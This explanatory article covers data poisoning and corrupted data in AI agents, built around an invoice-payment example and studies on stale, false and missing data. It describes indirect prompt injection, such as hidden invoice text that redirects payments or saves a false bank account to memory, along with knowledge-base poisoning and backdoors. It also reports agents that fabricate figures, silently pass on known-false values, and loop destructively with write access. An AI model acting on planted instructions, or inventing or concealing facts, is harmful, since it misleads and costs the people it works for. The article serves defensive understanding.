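# Data poisoning in AI agents: how inaccurate, incomplete, outdated, biased and planted data leads to harm

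## How data reaches an AI agent and what counts as poisoning

Data poisoning originally meant tampering with the data a machine-learning model learns from so that the model misbehaves. The term is now also applied to AI agents, and some people use it for any bad data that leads an agent to take a bad action, regardless of who or what made it bad. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps and uses tools to act, for example to send email, run code or make payments. It works mostly on data it did not produce, and an error in that data can lead it to act wrongly before anyone has looked at the data.

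Suppose a manufacturer's accounts department uses an AI agent to pay suppliers. The agent reads each invoice that suppliers email, looks up the agreed price in the contract and pays. An invoice arrives for 500 steel brackets at $4.20 each, a total of $2,100. The task is easy, but data from six places affects whether the agent pays the $2,100 and whose account receives it.

### Where data enters

Long before an agent handles an invoice, the developer of its underlying model pretrains the model on an enormous body of text, which nobody reads in full. From this text the model learns what an invoice is, what "net 30" means and how companies write to one another. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an estimate of 11 trillion tokens, or word fragments, for a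 model with 520 billion parameters. To get that much text, developers scrape a wide range of sources. Some published datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker who buys one of the listed domains can change what the next person to download the dataset gets.

Fine-tuning then adapts the model with a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. For agents, these can include traces, which are recorded sequences of observations and actions. If the traces come from a department whose clerks approved any invoice within 5% of the contract price, the new agent may well do the same, though no written policy mentions the practice. Pretraining and fine-tuning both shape the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and a company that rents the model usually cannot inspect the training data.

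The agent receives all other data while it works. To check the $4.20, it searches a store of contracts and adds the best match to its input, a step known as retrieval. OWASP is a non-profit that publishes security advice for software developers. *Development-time threats*, part of one of its guides, recommends protecting such a store in the same way as training data, because both control what the model does. An edited contract can take effect at the next query, whereas a change to training data has no effect until somebody trains a model on it.

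The agent may also have long-term memory, which consists of notes it saves in one session and reads in later ones, such as that one supplier bills in two parts or that another changed banks in March. Dash, Ge and colleagues point out in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) that agents build these notes from web pages, emails, documents and tool outputs, and later treat them as trusted knowledge. Current systems have no robust way to track a note's provenance, the record of where it came from and who could have changed it.

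Tools also return data. The supplier's email is a tool result, since the agent called a mail program to get it. The software that converts the attached PDF may read 4.20 as 4.70, and the accounts ledger returns whatever bank details it holds for the supplier. Vassilev and colleagues describe an agent as a loop in which software prompts a model, carries out the call the model selects, and puts the result into the next prompt. A wrong result at one step therefore becomes part of the input to the next.

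The last piece is a message from the purchasing department's agent that the brackets have arrived. The invoice agent cannot check the warehouse itself, so it inherits any errors in the data the purchasing agent read. It may also have no way to check that the message came from the purchasing agent. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, which reproduces OWASP's list of risks for agents, has a separate entry for this route, "Insecure Inter-Agent Communication".

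When the model decides what to pay, the email, the contract, the notes, the ledger entry and the message are all part of one continuous text. Vassilev and colleagues trace many security weaknesses of language-model applications to the fact that data and instructions reach the model through the same channel. They compare this flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Dash and colleagues add that a model cannot reliably tell which source a statement in its input came from. A sentence in a supplier's email can therefore influence the model as much as a clause in a signed contract, unless the system's developers took steps to prevent it.

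### Two uses of the term

The narrow use of "poisoning" comes from the study of attacks on machine learning, which started in spam filtering. In 2004, researchers at Dalhousie University mixed common English words into the spam used to train and test a filter. In one test, the share of flagged messages that really were spam fell from 84% to 67%. Vassilev and colleagues, however, date the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Their glossary defines a poisoning attack as an adversary's interference with a model during training, and data poisoning as the kind in which the adversary controls part of the training data.

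A forged price list in the contract store meets only one of them. Vassilev and colleagues call the power to alter what a model reads at run time "resource control", and they class the attacks that depend on it as indirect prompt injection. They still use the word "poisoning" for a technique in that class, "knowledge base poisoning", in which an attacker plants documents in a retrieval store to get a chosen answer to a chosen question.

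OWASP's definition is somewhat wider. *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, an entry in OWASP's list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models, covers the manipulation of pre-training, fine-tuning or embedding data "to introduce vulnerabilities, backdoors, or biases". A backdoor is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a specific trigger is present. Embedding means converting text into numerical vectors, which many retrieval stores use to find documents of similar meaning, so the definition extends at least partly to the contract store. Although "manipulation" implies an attacker, the entry also includes examples that don't need one, such as unverified training data that raises the risk of erroneous outputs and toxic data that nobody filtered.

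The definition of poisoning has kept changing. An earlier version of the entry, OWASP's *LLM03*, was titled "Training Data Poisoning", although its definition already mentioned embedding. OWASP (2026) released a new edition of the list in August. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* (2026), a training company's summary of that edition, describes poisoning as harm "baked in rather than injected at runtime" but counts retrieval among the stages where it can happen. These statements seem to conflict, since retrieval happens at runtime, but "baked in" probably now means stored anywhere the agent will look again.

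OWASP's separate list for agents goes further and includes "Memory & Context Poisoning", which needs no training run. *OWASP ASI06 Explained*, by the security-audit firm Zealynx, names three routes: planted documents in a retrieval store, corrupted notes in long-term memory, and attacker text that crowds legitimate material out of the model's input. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a co-lead of the entry writes that the core issue is that an agent carries untrusted input forward rather than just processing it.

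In its broadest sense, "data poisoning" means any corrupted data an agent relies on, whether or not an attacker corrupted it. "Corrupted data" is the better name for this class because it doesn't imply how the data went wrong.

### Five kinds of corrupted data

Accounts of bad data for agents usually list five kinds. Inaccurate data is already wrong when it is recorded, as when a clerk types $42.00 instead of $4.20. Incomplete data lacks something the task needs, as when the data store holds a contract but not the amendment granting a discount on orders above 400 units. Stale data was once correct but no longer is, like last year's price list. Biased data leans systematically one way, although every record in it may be true. If a company's past fraud cases involve mostly foreign suppliers because auditors mostly checked foreign suppliers, an agent trained on those cases will tend to hold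 up foreign invoices. Deliberate poisoning means planting or altering data to change what a model or agent does.

These five do not belong in one list. Inaccuracy, incompleteness, staleness and bias describe what is wrong with the data. Deliberate poisoning describes why it is wrong, and it can produce any of the other four. Laid out on two axes, the invoice agent's troubles look like this:

| What is wrong | Accidental defect | Deliberate poisoning |
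|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate | A clerk types $42.00 for $4.20 | A fraudster uploads a forged price list |
| Incomplete | The scanner skips the page with the discount | A supplier leaves the discount page out of the file it sends |
| Stale | Nobody uploads this year's cheaper prices | A supplier re-sends an expired, dearer list and hopes the agent will use it |
| Biased | Past fraud cases come mostly from foreign suppliers | A supplier floods the agent's sources with praise of itself |

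The forged price list is both inaccurate and deliberate, so it belongs in both categories. On every order, the company loses the difference between the forged price and the real one. It should also expect another attempt, because someone forged the list on purpose.

Some of the rows overlap. An out-of-date price is also false today, but it needs a different fix, because checking the record against the original document won't reveal the error when both show the same price. Incomplete data can also be biased if the missing records have something in common. A scanner that skips pages at random leaves the file incomplete, but one that fails only on one supplier's coloured paper also skews the agent's picture of that supplier.

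Intent comes in degrees too. Read literally, the definition of deliberate poisoning would include ordinary marketing, because a supplier that words its product pages so that purchasing agents rank them highly also means to influence an agent. The person who forged the price list, unlike an ordinary marketer, wants the agent to act on something false or against the wishes of the people it works for. That distinction settles most cases but leaves a few arguable.

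Some deliberate poisoning fits none of the four rows. A planted instruction to skip the price check for one supplier is neither true nor false. Training data can also mislead without a wrong label. Vassilev and colleagues describe "clean-label" poisoning, in which attackers supply training examples but somebody else labels them. In their example, anyone can submit a file to a malware collection, and anti-virus software assigns the label. The attacker works by choosing and constructing the files.

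### Where prompt injection and hallucination fit

In indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. For example, an invoice might contain an instruction, in white text on a white page, to send the payment to a different account. A forged price list misleads the agent through false prices rather than instructions, and would mislead a careful human clerk too. Software that scans incoming text for commands might catch the hidden instruction in the invoice, but it would not

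detect the false prices.

Prompt injection and memory poisoning also differ in how long they last. An injected instruction works only while it is in the model's input, so the attacker has to get it there each time. Dash and colleagues stress that memory poisoning needs only one successful write.

The two overlap when the injected instruction is to save something. Say the white text contains an instruction to remember a new bank account for the bracket supplier. The agent saves a note, and the session ends. Three weeks later a genuine invoice arrives, correct in every line, and the agent pays it into the attacker's account. The agent is acting on a note it wrote itself, and the second session contains no injection in the ordinary sense. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's analysis, describes the same effect in retrieval stores, where an injection taints every later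 interaction that reads from the store.

Prompt injection and memory poisoning overlap only partly. Many injections never reach the agent's memory. Agents also save notes in several ways, some of which don't require a command, so a plausible false statement that looks worth keeping can enter memory without any instruction.

Hallucination is not data poisoning. If the agent retrieves the correct contract and the model still reports the wrong price, $4.60, the error is in the model's output and there is no bad record to correct. OWASP lists false output under Misinformation, a separate entry from Data and Model Poisoning.

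The evidence behind OWASP's 2026 list suggests that separating poisoning from misinformation matters in practice. According to Invicti, OWASP combined a practitioner vote, weighted at three-quarters, with data on 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the ten in the vote but near the top by incident count, the widest gap on the list. Incident counts have limits, because public databases hold only what people report. Prompt injection, first in the vote, would have dropped out of the ten on incident counts alone, which OWASP thinks is due to good defences. Still, misinformation appears to be common, and labelling every wrong output "poisoning" would classify these failures as attacks and lead people to look for attackers who don't exist.

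Real cases can mix the two. If the contract is missing from the store and the model fills the gap with a typical price for brackets, the missing document is a defect in the data and the invented price is a hallucination. If the agent has memory and saves the $4.60 as the contract price, then in its next session it reads an inaccurate record that was created unintentionally.

### Whether accidents belong under the word

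People who apply "poisoning" to accidents have a reasonable case. A typo and a forgery enter through the same store, mislead the agent in the same way and cost the company the same money. Some of the precautions are also the same. OWASP recommends data quality assurance against "intended and unintended data issues", and FireTail's *LLM04*, a vendor's explanation of OWASP's 2025 entry, says that developers can "inadvertently contribute to data poisoning" by failing to restrict what a model takes in. Intent is also hard to infer from the data. Vassilev and colleagues report work showing that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from naturally occurring features of training data. When the company discovers that it has overpaid for brackets, it does not yet know whether the cause was a slip or a fraud. In either case, it starts by finding the record,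 its source and who could have changed it.

Vassilev and colleagues nonetheless leave accidents out of their scope, though they acknowledge that design and implementation flaws cause failures "such as inaccuracy" without any adversary. The best argument for leaving them out is that an adversary can choose the most damaging error. Suppose there are 1,000 unpaid invoices, 990 for $1,000 each and ten for $100,000 each, and a wrong bank account number loses the whole amount of an invoice. One random error loses $1,990 on average, while one chosen error loses $100,000, about fifty times as much. The actual gap is larger, because a mistyped account number will often belong to nobody and the payment will bounce, while the attacker's account can receive the money.

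Unlike an accidental error, which stays fixed once corrected, an adversary adapts. A fraudster who finds the price list locked will try the bank details. This makes defence harder, as research on training data shows. Vassilev and colleagues note that when poisoning degrades a model's overall performance, it usually shows up in ordinary accuracy figures, as a large accidental error would. Targeted poisoning changes the model's behaviour on only a few chosen cases, and they call it "notoriously challenging" to defend against. For backdoors, methods that clean the training set work better when the poisoned share is fairly large than when the attack is stealthy.

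Calling both accidents and attacks "poisoning" does little harm when investigators are tracing a loss back through the data pipeline, the whole route by which data reaches the agent. It does a great deal of harm when they are judging a defence, because a filter that catches 99% of random typing errors may catch none of the errors an attacker would choose.

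## Inaccurate and incomplete data

Accidental errors may be easier to filter out than errors an attacker has chosen, but no filter catches all of them. The two simplest kinds are inaccuracy, where a value does not match reality, and incompleteness, where something the task needs is missing. The missing part may be a single value (a blank price field), a whole record (an amendment the scanner skipped) or the context that gives a value its meaning (a price of 4.20 that could be for one bracket or a box of ten).

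Missing data is usually harder to notice than inaccurate data. When the contract database lists a bracket at $42.00 and the supplier bills the agreed $4.20, an agent that compares the two prices has a reason to stop. But if the database lacks an amendment that takes 5% off orders above 400 brackets, and the supplier has forgotten the discount too, an invoice for 500 brackets matches the contract on file. The agent pays $2,100, and the company loses $105. To catch the mistake, the agent would have to know that the contract had been amended.

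A blank field, which databases mark with a special value called null, is an exception because anyone who opens the record can see the gap. But a visible gap can still do damage, as one company found in 2026 when its accounting agent encountered a null value.

### A null value and a $50,000 bill

The case comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google Cloud's security consultancy. The trade news site Help Net Security covered the report in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026), and *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retold the incident step by step. A global financial-services company, which Churchill does not name, was using an agent to sort out irregularities in its ledger. The company let the agent both read and change the records in its billing systems.

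The agent reached a record with a corrupted null value and called a formatting tool to deal with it. The tool failed, and the agent repeatedly tried and failed to force a correction. In under an hour, with no attacker involved, it made more than 15,000 expensive API calls (requests to another program), ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions.

That works out at roughly $3.30 a call and at least four calls a second, too fast for anyone to follow by eye. Still, the company had several chances to stop the process. A validation check on the ledger could have set aside any row with a malformed field before the agent read it. The agent could also have stopped when the formatting tool failed. Churchill argues that an agent should "fail closed" when it meets an error it cannot resolve, which means it stops and passes the problem to a person. The company would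 then have had one unreconciled ledger entry. Even an agent built to retry needs a limit on attempts, since a tool that has failed ten times on the same record will probably fail again.

A spending cap would have limited the loss even if nobody had anticipated null values. Churchill recommends a cap that software checks before each paid call. At this incident's average call rate and price, a cap of 200 calls would have stopped the agent in under a minute, after it had spent about $670. An alert on the cloud bill would have come too late. InfoQ (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud logs a call within minutes, but the cost appears in billing data a day later. An alert tied to the log might have caught the loop partway through.

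Without write access, the agent could only have proposed corrections for someone else to apply. It would still have wasted the money, but it could not have changed live billing data.

Churchill blames how the company specified the agent, which seems right. The null then matters less than the story suggests, because any record that broke the formatting tool might have set off the same loop. The null determined when the loop started, but the loop cost as much as it did because the agent lacked limits. One anonymous case cannot show how often agents fail like this. Experiments in which researchers deliberately corrupt the data are better evidence of that.

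### Experiments with wrong values

*SHIELDA* (2025), a framework for handling errors in agents' work, describes a failure less obvious than the formatting tool's, in which a tool runs without reporting an error but returns false or misleading output. Its examples include a broken calculator that returns 205 when the answer is 25, and a service that finds no grocery stores in a populated area.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared open failures with silent ones. It tested six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families on 24 multi-step tasks in simulated settings such as travel booking and share trading. In most of the 1,920 runs, software inserted one fault. In the open failures, the tool timed out, disappeared or rejected the agent's call, and the agent received an error message. In the silent failures, the call succeeded but the result was false, for example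 a number 20 to 60 percent off.

The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an error message and 58.8% of runs with a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs with no inserted fault, partly because the simulated services produce errors of their own, such as failed logins, so a wrong value raised the rate by only 32 percentage points. Kraishan used another model to judge whether an agent had reacted. That model agreed with a human on about 86% of a sample, so small differences in these rates mean little, but the gap between error messages and wrong values is far too large to be an effect of the judging.

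Agents that noticed a fault did not always respond usefully either. In as many as 22.2% of runs, they reacted to a fault by calling one tool at least three times in a row. They rarely repeated exactly the same call, so they seem to have been trying variations rather than stuck in a loop, but the accounting agent's 15,000 calls may have begun in a similar way.

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured how often false content from tools appeared in an agent's final answer. The researchers gave 14 models a web search tool, a second model that summarised documents, and a tool that ran code for arithmetic, then tampered with what these tools returned. They also counted how often the false content appeared in answers to questions that the same model had answered correctly without tools.

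| Tool | False content adopted | Adopted although the model could answer correctly alone |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summaries by a second model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code for arithmetic | 35.5% | 33.5% |

These are averages for plausible errors, such as naming a former German chancellor as the current one. That example is also outdated information, which has its own causes. Agents adopted less plausible errors less often. When the search results gave "11" as the answer to a question about a person, or made a similar substitution, agents adopted it in 12.6% of cases.

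The right-hand column is the worrying one because some models abandoned correct answers they already knew, whereas relying on a search tool for something you don't know is sensible. All 14 models knew without help that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after reading doctored results. In some of the recorded reasoning, agents questioned a result, wrote down the correct value, and then gave the user the false one with no warning.

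A simple plausibility check would miss many of these errors. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), a study of data-analysis agents, points out that checking whether an amount is positive or within a reasonable range doesn't reveal that it belongs to the wrong entity. If the contract search returns $4.70, the correct price of a thicker bracket, it will pass a range check for brackets. The agent needs evidence that the price is for the right part.

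Making agents double-check their data seems to solve only part of the problem. *RITE* (2026), a benchmark that inserts plausible but wrong results into online-shopping tasks, found that getting agents to look for errors is easier than getting them to repair the ones they find. An agent that finds two prices for the same bracket still has to work out which is right, or ask.

### Experiments with missing information

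An agent can turn a missing value into a wrong one by itself. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) tested agents on realistic tool failures, including locked databases and query results cut off partway. The worst response was to state a specific answer the agent had never obtained. If an agent reports that the data is unavailable, someone can fetch it, but an invented figure looks like any other figure. Adding a second model to check the agent's claims against the tools' output reduced fabrication.

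That failure begins with a broken tool, but often the tools work and the user leaves something out. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) presents 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses, in which a simulated operator knows facts that appear in neither the request nor the records. The agent can ask the operator for them. Optimisation software determined in advance which facts would change the best plan, and the tasks also include similar-sounding facts that would not.

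Four frontier models produced infeasible first plans on 58–98% of tasks when facts were missing, compared with 5–28% when they had all the facts at the start. Missing facts, rather than poor planning, therefore caused most of the failures. The models' questions uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of those that did not, which suggests that the models chose what to ask only slightly better than chance.

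A similar problem arises when a lookup hides a record. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents in a retail system where two customers matched the same search. When the lookup returned only the wrong customer, or returned that customer first, agents changed the wrong person's account and leaked that person's data. Many agents wrote to whichever record they were shown. Showing all the matches reduced the harm but revealed the other customer's street name, even when the details were partly masked. The most effective fix was to have the agent pass the user's street to the server to check, so the agent never had to choose between the two customers. This design prevented both harms when the user was truthful.

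This experiment is the closest to the case of the missing contract amendment. The agent that changed the wrong account read a real, accurate record and followed the instruction it had. It had no information that a second record existed, and rereading the first would not have provided it.

*ACCORD* (2026) examined 30 failures on each of two benchmarks, one of household tasks described in text and one of everyday apps. The agent had acted before it had the information it needed in 8 of the household failures and 11 of the app failures. *ACCORD* attributes these failures to agents treating the search for information as optional when they are confident enough in their existing guess, whether or not that guess fits the situation. The samples are small, and these are shares of failures rather than of all tasks, but the explanation fits the planning results well.

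*AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of when agents should hold back, gives no credit to an agent that acts first and mentions its doubts afterwards. This is a sensible rule for any task that involves moving money. *AgentHabit* (2026) makes a finer distinction between agents that go ahead on a stated assumption and those that treat the assumption as fact. If an agent makes a payment and adds "I assumed the price was per bracket", the accounts department knows what to check.

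Language models on their own also filled gaps. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), a paper on people who use AI to represent themselves in court, cites a 2025 study by Yang and others (separate from the tool experiments above) in which models replaced omitted facts with assumed values 41.1% of the time without saying so. A clerk asked to pay "the usual amount" to an unfamiliar supplier would probably ask a colleague how much to pay.

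### The argument that agents magnify errors

Companies had bad data long before they had AI agents. The argument that agents make the problem worse depends on three premises, some stronger than others.

The first premise is that agents act without review. When software only produced reports, someone usually had a chance to catch a wrong figure before any money was sent. An invoice agent can read the figure and send the payment in the same minute. The accounting agent acted without review, and so did Air Canada's chatbot, which gave a customer wrong information about refunds without an employee checking it. Many agents work this way because companies set them up to, so companies can change it. Requiring a person to approve every payment above $1,000 removes the problem for large invoices, as long as the person actually reads them.

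The second premise is that agents chain steps, so one wrong value feeds the next calculation. *RITE* describes how a corrupted value passes through later tool calls and alters the final output. In a test by Yang and colleagues, six models had to retrieve a fact and then use it in a calculation. Average accuracy was above 98% with correct results, but fell to between 19.8% and 26.2% when both the fact and the calculation were corrupted. This shows that agents fail to repair a bad chain, but because the researchers corrupted both steps, it doesn't show how far a single error grows. The chain also hides the original error. If a wrong unit price leads to a wrong payment and then a wrong cash forecast, whoever reads the forecast (perhaps another agent) can't see the unit price to check it.

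The third premise is scale. PYMNTS's *Billtrust CTO Says a 1% AI Error Rate Can Create 100 Problems* (2026) reports a payments-software executive's view that a 1% error rate can mean 100 problems a day. That implies 10,000 decisions a day, which is plausible for a large billing department, but Billtrust sells products for this market and has a reason to stress the danger. Speed also lets a mistake repeat before anyone notices it, though this can happen in software without agents, as Unity Software's loss from bad advertising data shows. Copies of an agent may add to the effect because they share the same training, whereas one of ten clerks given a faulty price list might remember the old price. Even so, copies can behave differently. Kraishan found that two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time.

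People often support the argument with a short calculation. Suppose that 1% of records are wrong and that a task uses 20 of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 records are right is 0.99 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 82%. So the share of tasks that touch at least one error is

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 0.18, or about 18%.

If each record has an independent probability p of being wrong, a task that uses n records has a 1 − (1 − p)^n probability of using at least one wrong record. At an error rate of 1%, that probability is about 5% for a task that uses five records and about 63% for one that uses 100.

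A clerk who consulted the same 20 records would encounter a wrong one just as often as an agent, because nothing in the formula is specific to AI. The calculation shows that a low error rate in the data can still affect many tasks. It indicates a problem specific to agents only if they handle errors worse than clerks do or read more records per task.

The 18% figure also assumes that errors are independent, but real errors cluster. If someone entered a whole contract wrongly, every record for that supplier may be wrong while the rest are fine. In the most clustered case, where all 20 records in an affected task are wrong and every other task has no errors, only 1% of tasks include a wrong record. If the errors are spread so that no task has more than one, 20% do. The 18% figure is therefore close to the maximum, and clustering can lower it a great deal.

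However, those limits hold only if each record the agent reads has a 1% chance of being wrong. Agents read some records much more often than others, so the share of records that are wrong can be very different from the share of reads that return wrong data. For example, if every invoice task uses the same table of tax rates and the table is wrong, every task uses wrong data, even in a company where 99.9% of records are correct.

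Many errors are also harmless. A wrong fax number in a contract won't change what the agent pays. Kraishan's experiment offers some support, because a single wrong value did not clearly reduce how often agents reached the same end state as in a fault-free run. Only a missing tool did, lowering the rate from the usual 63.3% to 39.9%. But the wrong value was easier to recover from than a wrong price in a contract database. The software falsified one result once and left the underlying data intact, so a later lookup would return the correct value, whereas the database would return the wrong price again. Fault-free runs also varied so much that a modest effect could be hard to detect. If half of all errors are harmless, the 18% falls to about 9.5%, and if nine in ten are, it falls to 2%.

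Capable agents do not always catch false data by cross-checking. Yang and colleagues ran the search test on four stronger models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, and each adopted the plausible false answer about half the time. Even on questions they had answered correctly without a tool, the models adopted it in 33.3–40.0% of cases. Newer models may do better. The test was also harsh, since the search results for each question contained the same planted false answer. Searching again was therefore unlikely to expose it, whereas an honest typo rarely appears in every source at once.

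However, a model answering trivia can check a claim against its own knowledge, and agents adopted false content more often when they were less likely to know the material. No model learned this supplier's bracket price in training, so the invoice agent can only check one company record against another. This check can catch a mistyped price if a purchase order exists, but it can't detect an amendment that nobody stored.

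More reasoning does not reliably help agents handle faulty data. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the reasoning versions of two Qwen models adopted fewer plausible errors than the ordinary versions. In Kraishan's tests, reasoning models detected faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their ordinary versions, although they changed their plans more. Telling agents to verify results reduced adoption of false content in Yang and colleagues' tests but did not change detection in Kraishan's, perhaps because the wording and the tasks differed.

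A rough estimate can take the objections into account. If half of all errors are harmful and the agent acts on half of those, about 4.9% of tasks go wrong, or 49 in every 1,000 invoices. A clerk who caught nine out of ten harmful errors would get about 10 wrong. The claim that agents magnify errors depends on this difference, but the clerk's rate is a guess, while the agent's has at least some support from the search experiments.

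## Outdated data

Because stale data was correct when someone recorded it, a check at entry can't catch it.

Agents end up with outdated facts in three ways. The underlying model learned nothing after its training cutoff, the date when its developer stopped collecting text. Old documents stay in the agent's document store because people add this year's price list and forget to remove last year's. The agent's saved notes and the results it has already looked up also become outdated, sometimes within minutes. The company can remove old documents from its own store, but it can't retrain a model it rents, and removing documents doesn't help an agent that looked up a price ten minutes before it changed.

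### How often a copy is wrong

A simple model gives a rough idea of how much staleness to expect. Suppose a fact changes at random, λ times a year on average, and the company copies the current value into its store every T years. The chance that the fact has changed by time t after a copy is 1 − e^(−λt). Averaging this over the whole interval gives the share of time that the copy is wrong:

1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT)

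For a fact that changes once a year on average, the results are:

| Refresh interval | One fact is wrong | At least one of ten facts is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Weekly | 1.0% | 9% |
| Monthly | 4% | 34% |
| Yearly | 37% | 99% |

For short intervals, the share is close to λT/2, because a change falls, on average, halfway between two refreshes. The last column treats the ten facts as independent. If one job refreshes all ten at the same time, the monthly figure drops slightly, to 32%.

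The model also assumes that a change is equally likely on any day, however long ago the last one was. *Online Learning for Active Cache Synchronization* (2020) notes that this assumption is common in research on web crawling, where search engines face the same problem. Contract prices often don't change this way. If a supplier changes its prices every January 1, the formula gives 37% for any company that refreshes once a year, but a company that refreshes on January 2 is almost always right and one that refreshes on December 31 is almost always wrong.

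Other assumptions are that every refresh fetches the correct value, that facts never change back, and that the agent's tasks arrive at times unrelated to the refreshes. The least realistic assumption is probably that somebody refreshes the copy at all. A forgotten document is never refreshed, so its chance of being wrong keeps rising. If the fact it records changes once a year on average, that chance reaches 86% after two years.

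### Why search doesn't prefer the newer document

Suppose the contract store holds two price lists for the steel bracket, last year's at $4.50 and this year's at $4.20, and the agent searches for the current price. Similarity search ranks documents by how closely their meaning matches the query. Both lists name the same supplier and bracket, and they differ in price, which the query doesn't contain. Small differences in wording therefore decide which list comes first, and the word "current" in the query doesn't help if last year's list is also headed "Current prices". If the supplier bills the old price by mistake and the agent finds the old list, the invoice matches the list and the company overpays by $150 on 500 brackets.

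*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured how often search ranks an outdated version of a fact first. It used 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete plays for, and the data store held every version of each fact. On the 468 facts set aside for testing, similarity search ranked an outdated version first 53% of the time, and a standard keyword search did so 59% of the time.

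The obvious fix is to sort the best matches by date. This repaired the ranking but not always the answer, because the old version was still among the results that the model read. Murshed gave the top five results to two models and counted correct answers:

| Method | Current version ranked first | Qwen2.5 14B correct | GLM-4.6 correct | Correct when the model also saw the years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
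| Similarity search | 46.4% | 55.8% | 61.1% | 95.9% / 95.7% |
| Newer of the top two moved to first place | 92.5% | 32.9% | 67.7% | 95.7% / 94.4% |
| New version overwrites the old one | 97.2% | 97.9% | 97.4% | 97.9% / 97.0% |

Sorting the results made Qwen's answers worse. The order was at least part of the reason, because sorting helped Qwen when Murshed reversed the order. Just showing the year next to each statement fixed most of the problem for both models.

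Dates helped much less in an earlier test. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) wrote questions about facts that had changed between monthly snapshots of Wikipedia. Their prompt gave the current date and the date of each passage's last edit, and told the model to prefer the latest information. With one correct passage and six related but unhelpful ones, Llama 3.1 70B answered 92.6% of questions correctly and gave a wrong or misleading answer to 4.6%. Replacing one of the six with an outdated passage lowered correct answers to 79.8% and raised wrong or misleading ones to 15.9%. The age of the models may explain some of the difference from Murshed's results, but the documents may matter as much. Murshed used single sentences, each with its own year, whereas the Wikipedia passages were longer and their old and new versions were nearly identical.

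An outdated version of a fact can mislead a model more than unrelated text does. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu et al., 2026) tested two models on 74 questions, with four statements supplied for each. When one statement held the current fact and the other three were unrelated, both models answered every question correctly. When the obsolete version replaced one of the unrelated statements, Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy fell to 44.6% and Qwen3 14B's to 87.8%. Every wrong answer was the obsolete one, even though the prompt had explained that later statements replace earlier ones. However, the benchmark's updates are invented and often contradict what the models learned in training (one gives *The Marriage of Figaro* a new author), which probably pulled the models towards the old answers. No model will have learned the price of this supplier's brackets in training, so the effect on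 prices could be smaller.

### Facts that change after the agent has read them

A later event can make a memory obsolete without anyone mentioning the memory. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 400 scenarios. In one, a user says they cycle to work and months later mentions a broken leg. The researchers placed both remarks in long conversation histories and asked three questions about each scenario. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the existing models and memory systems they tested, got 55.2% right, and GPT-5.4 got 15.7%.

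Gemini was much less accurate when the question was worded as if the old fact were still true. In the easier half of the scenarios, where both remarks concern the same fact, it was right 92% of the time when asked whether the old fact still held. It was right only 30% of the time when the question implied that it did, as in a request for a bike maintenance plan "since the user rides every day". This is worrying for payments, because business emails are often worded this way. "Please pay into the usual account", for example, implies that the account hasn't changed.

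Commercial assistants have improved but still miss updates. *Supersede* (2026), a paper on training agents to update their memory, cites OpenAI's test of its own memory system, which correctly updated outdated context 75.1% of the time, up from 9.4% in 2024.

Data can become outdated even in the very short time between an agent reading it and acting on it. In *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026), agents booked clinic appointments in software that moved the session to another location after they had read the original one. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 16 trials. It succeeded in two when it was given a reminder to check the original page, with a link, and in 15 when the confirmation screen showed the current location.

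The same model, Opus 5, did recheck in a second task, where the limit on an insurance payout changed partway through. It reread the policy unprompted and approved the right amount in all ten trials. Claude Sonnet 5 approved the right amount in only one of ten, but in nine of ten when the screen showed the policy again at approval. These samples are tiny, and Sonnet's gain is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests in the study, though the clinic result is.

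### Software that changes under the agent

Training cutoffs cause obvious problems in programming, because software libraries change all the time. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 270 changes to Python libraries that came after the models' training cutoffs. Each prompt described a change and asked for code that used it. The models made some attempt to follow the update in about three-quarters of their answers, and 42.55% of the code ran. Adding the full documentation raised the share that ran to 66.36%. The models were old even then (GPT-4o-mini and CodeLlama, for example), so current ones would surely score higher. The study still shows that giving a model new facts doesn't guarantee that it will use them correctly.

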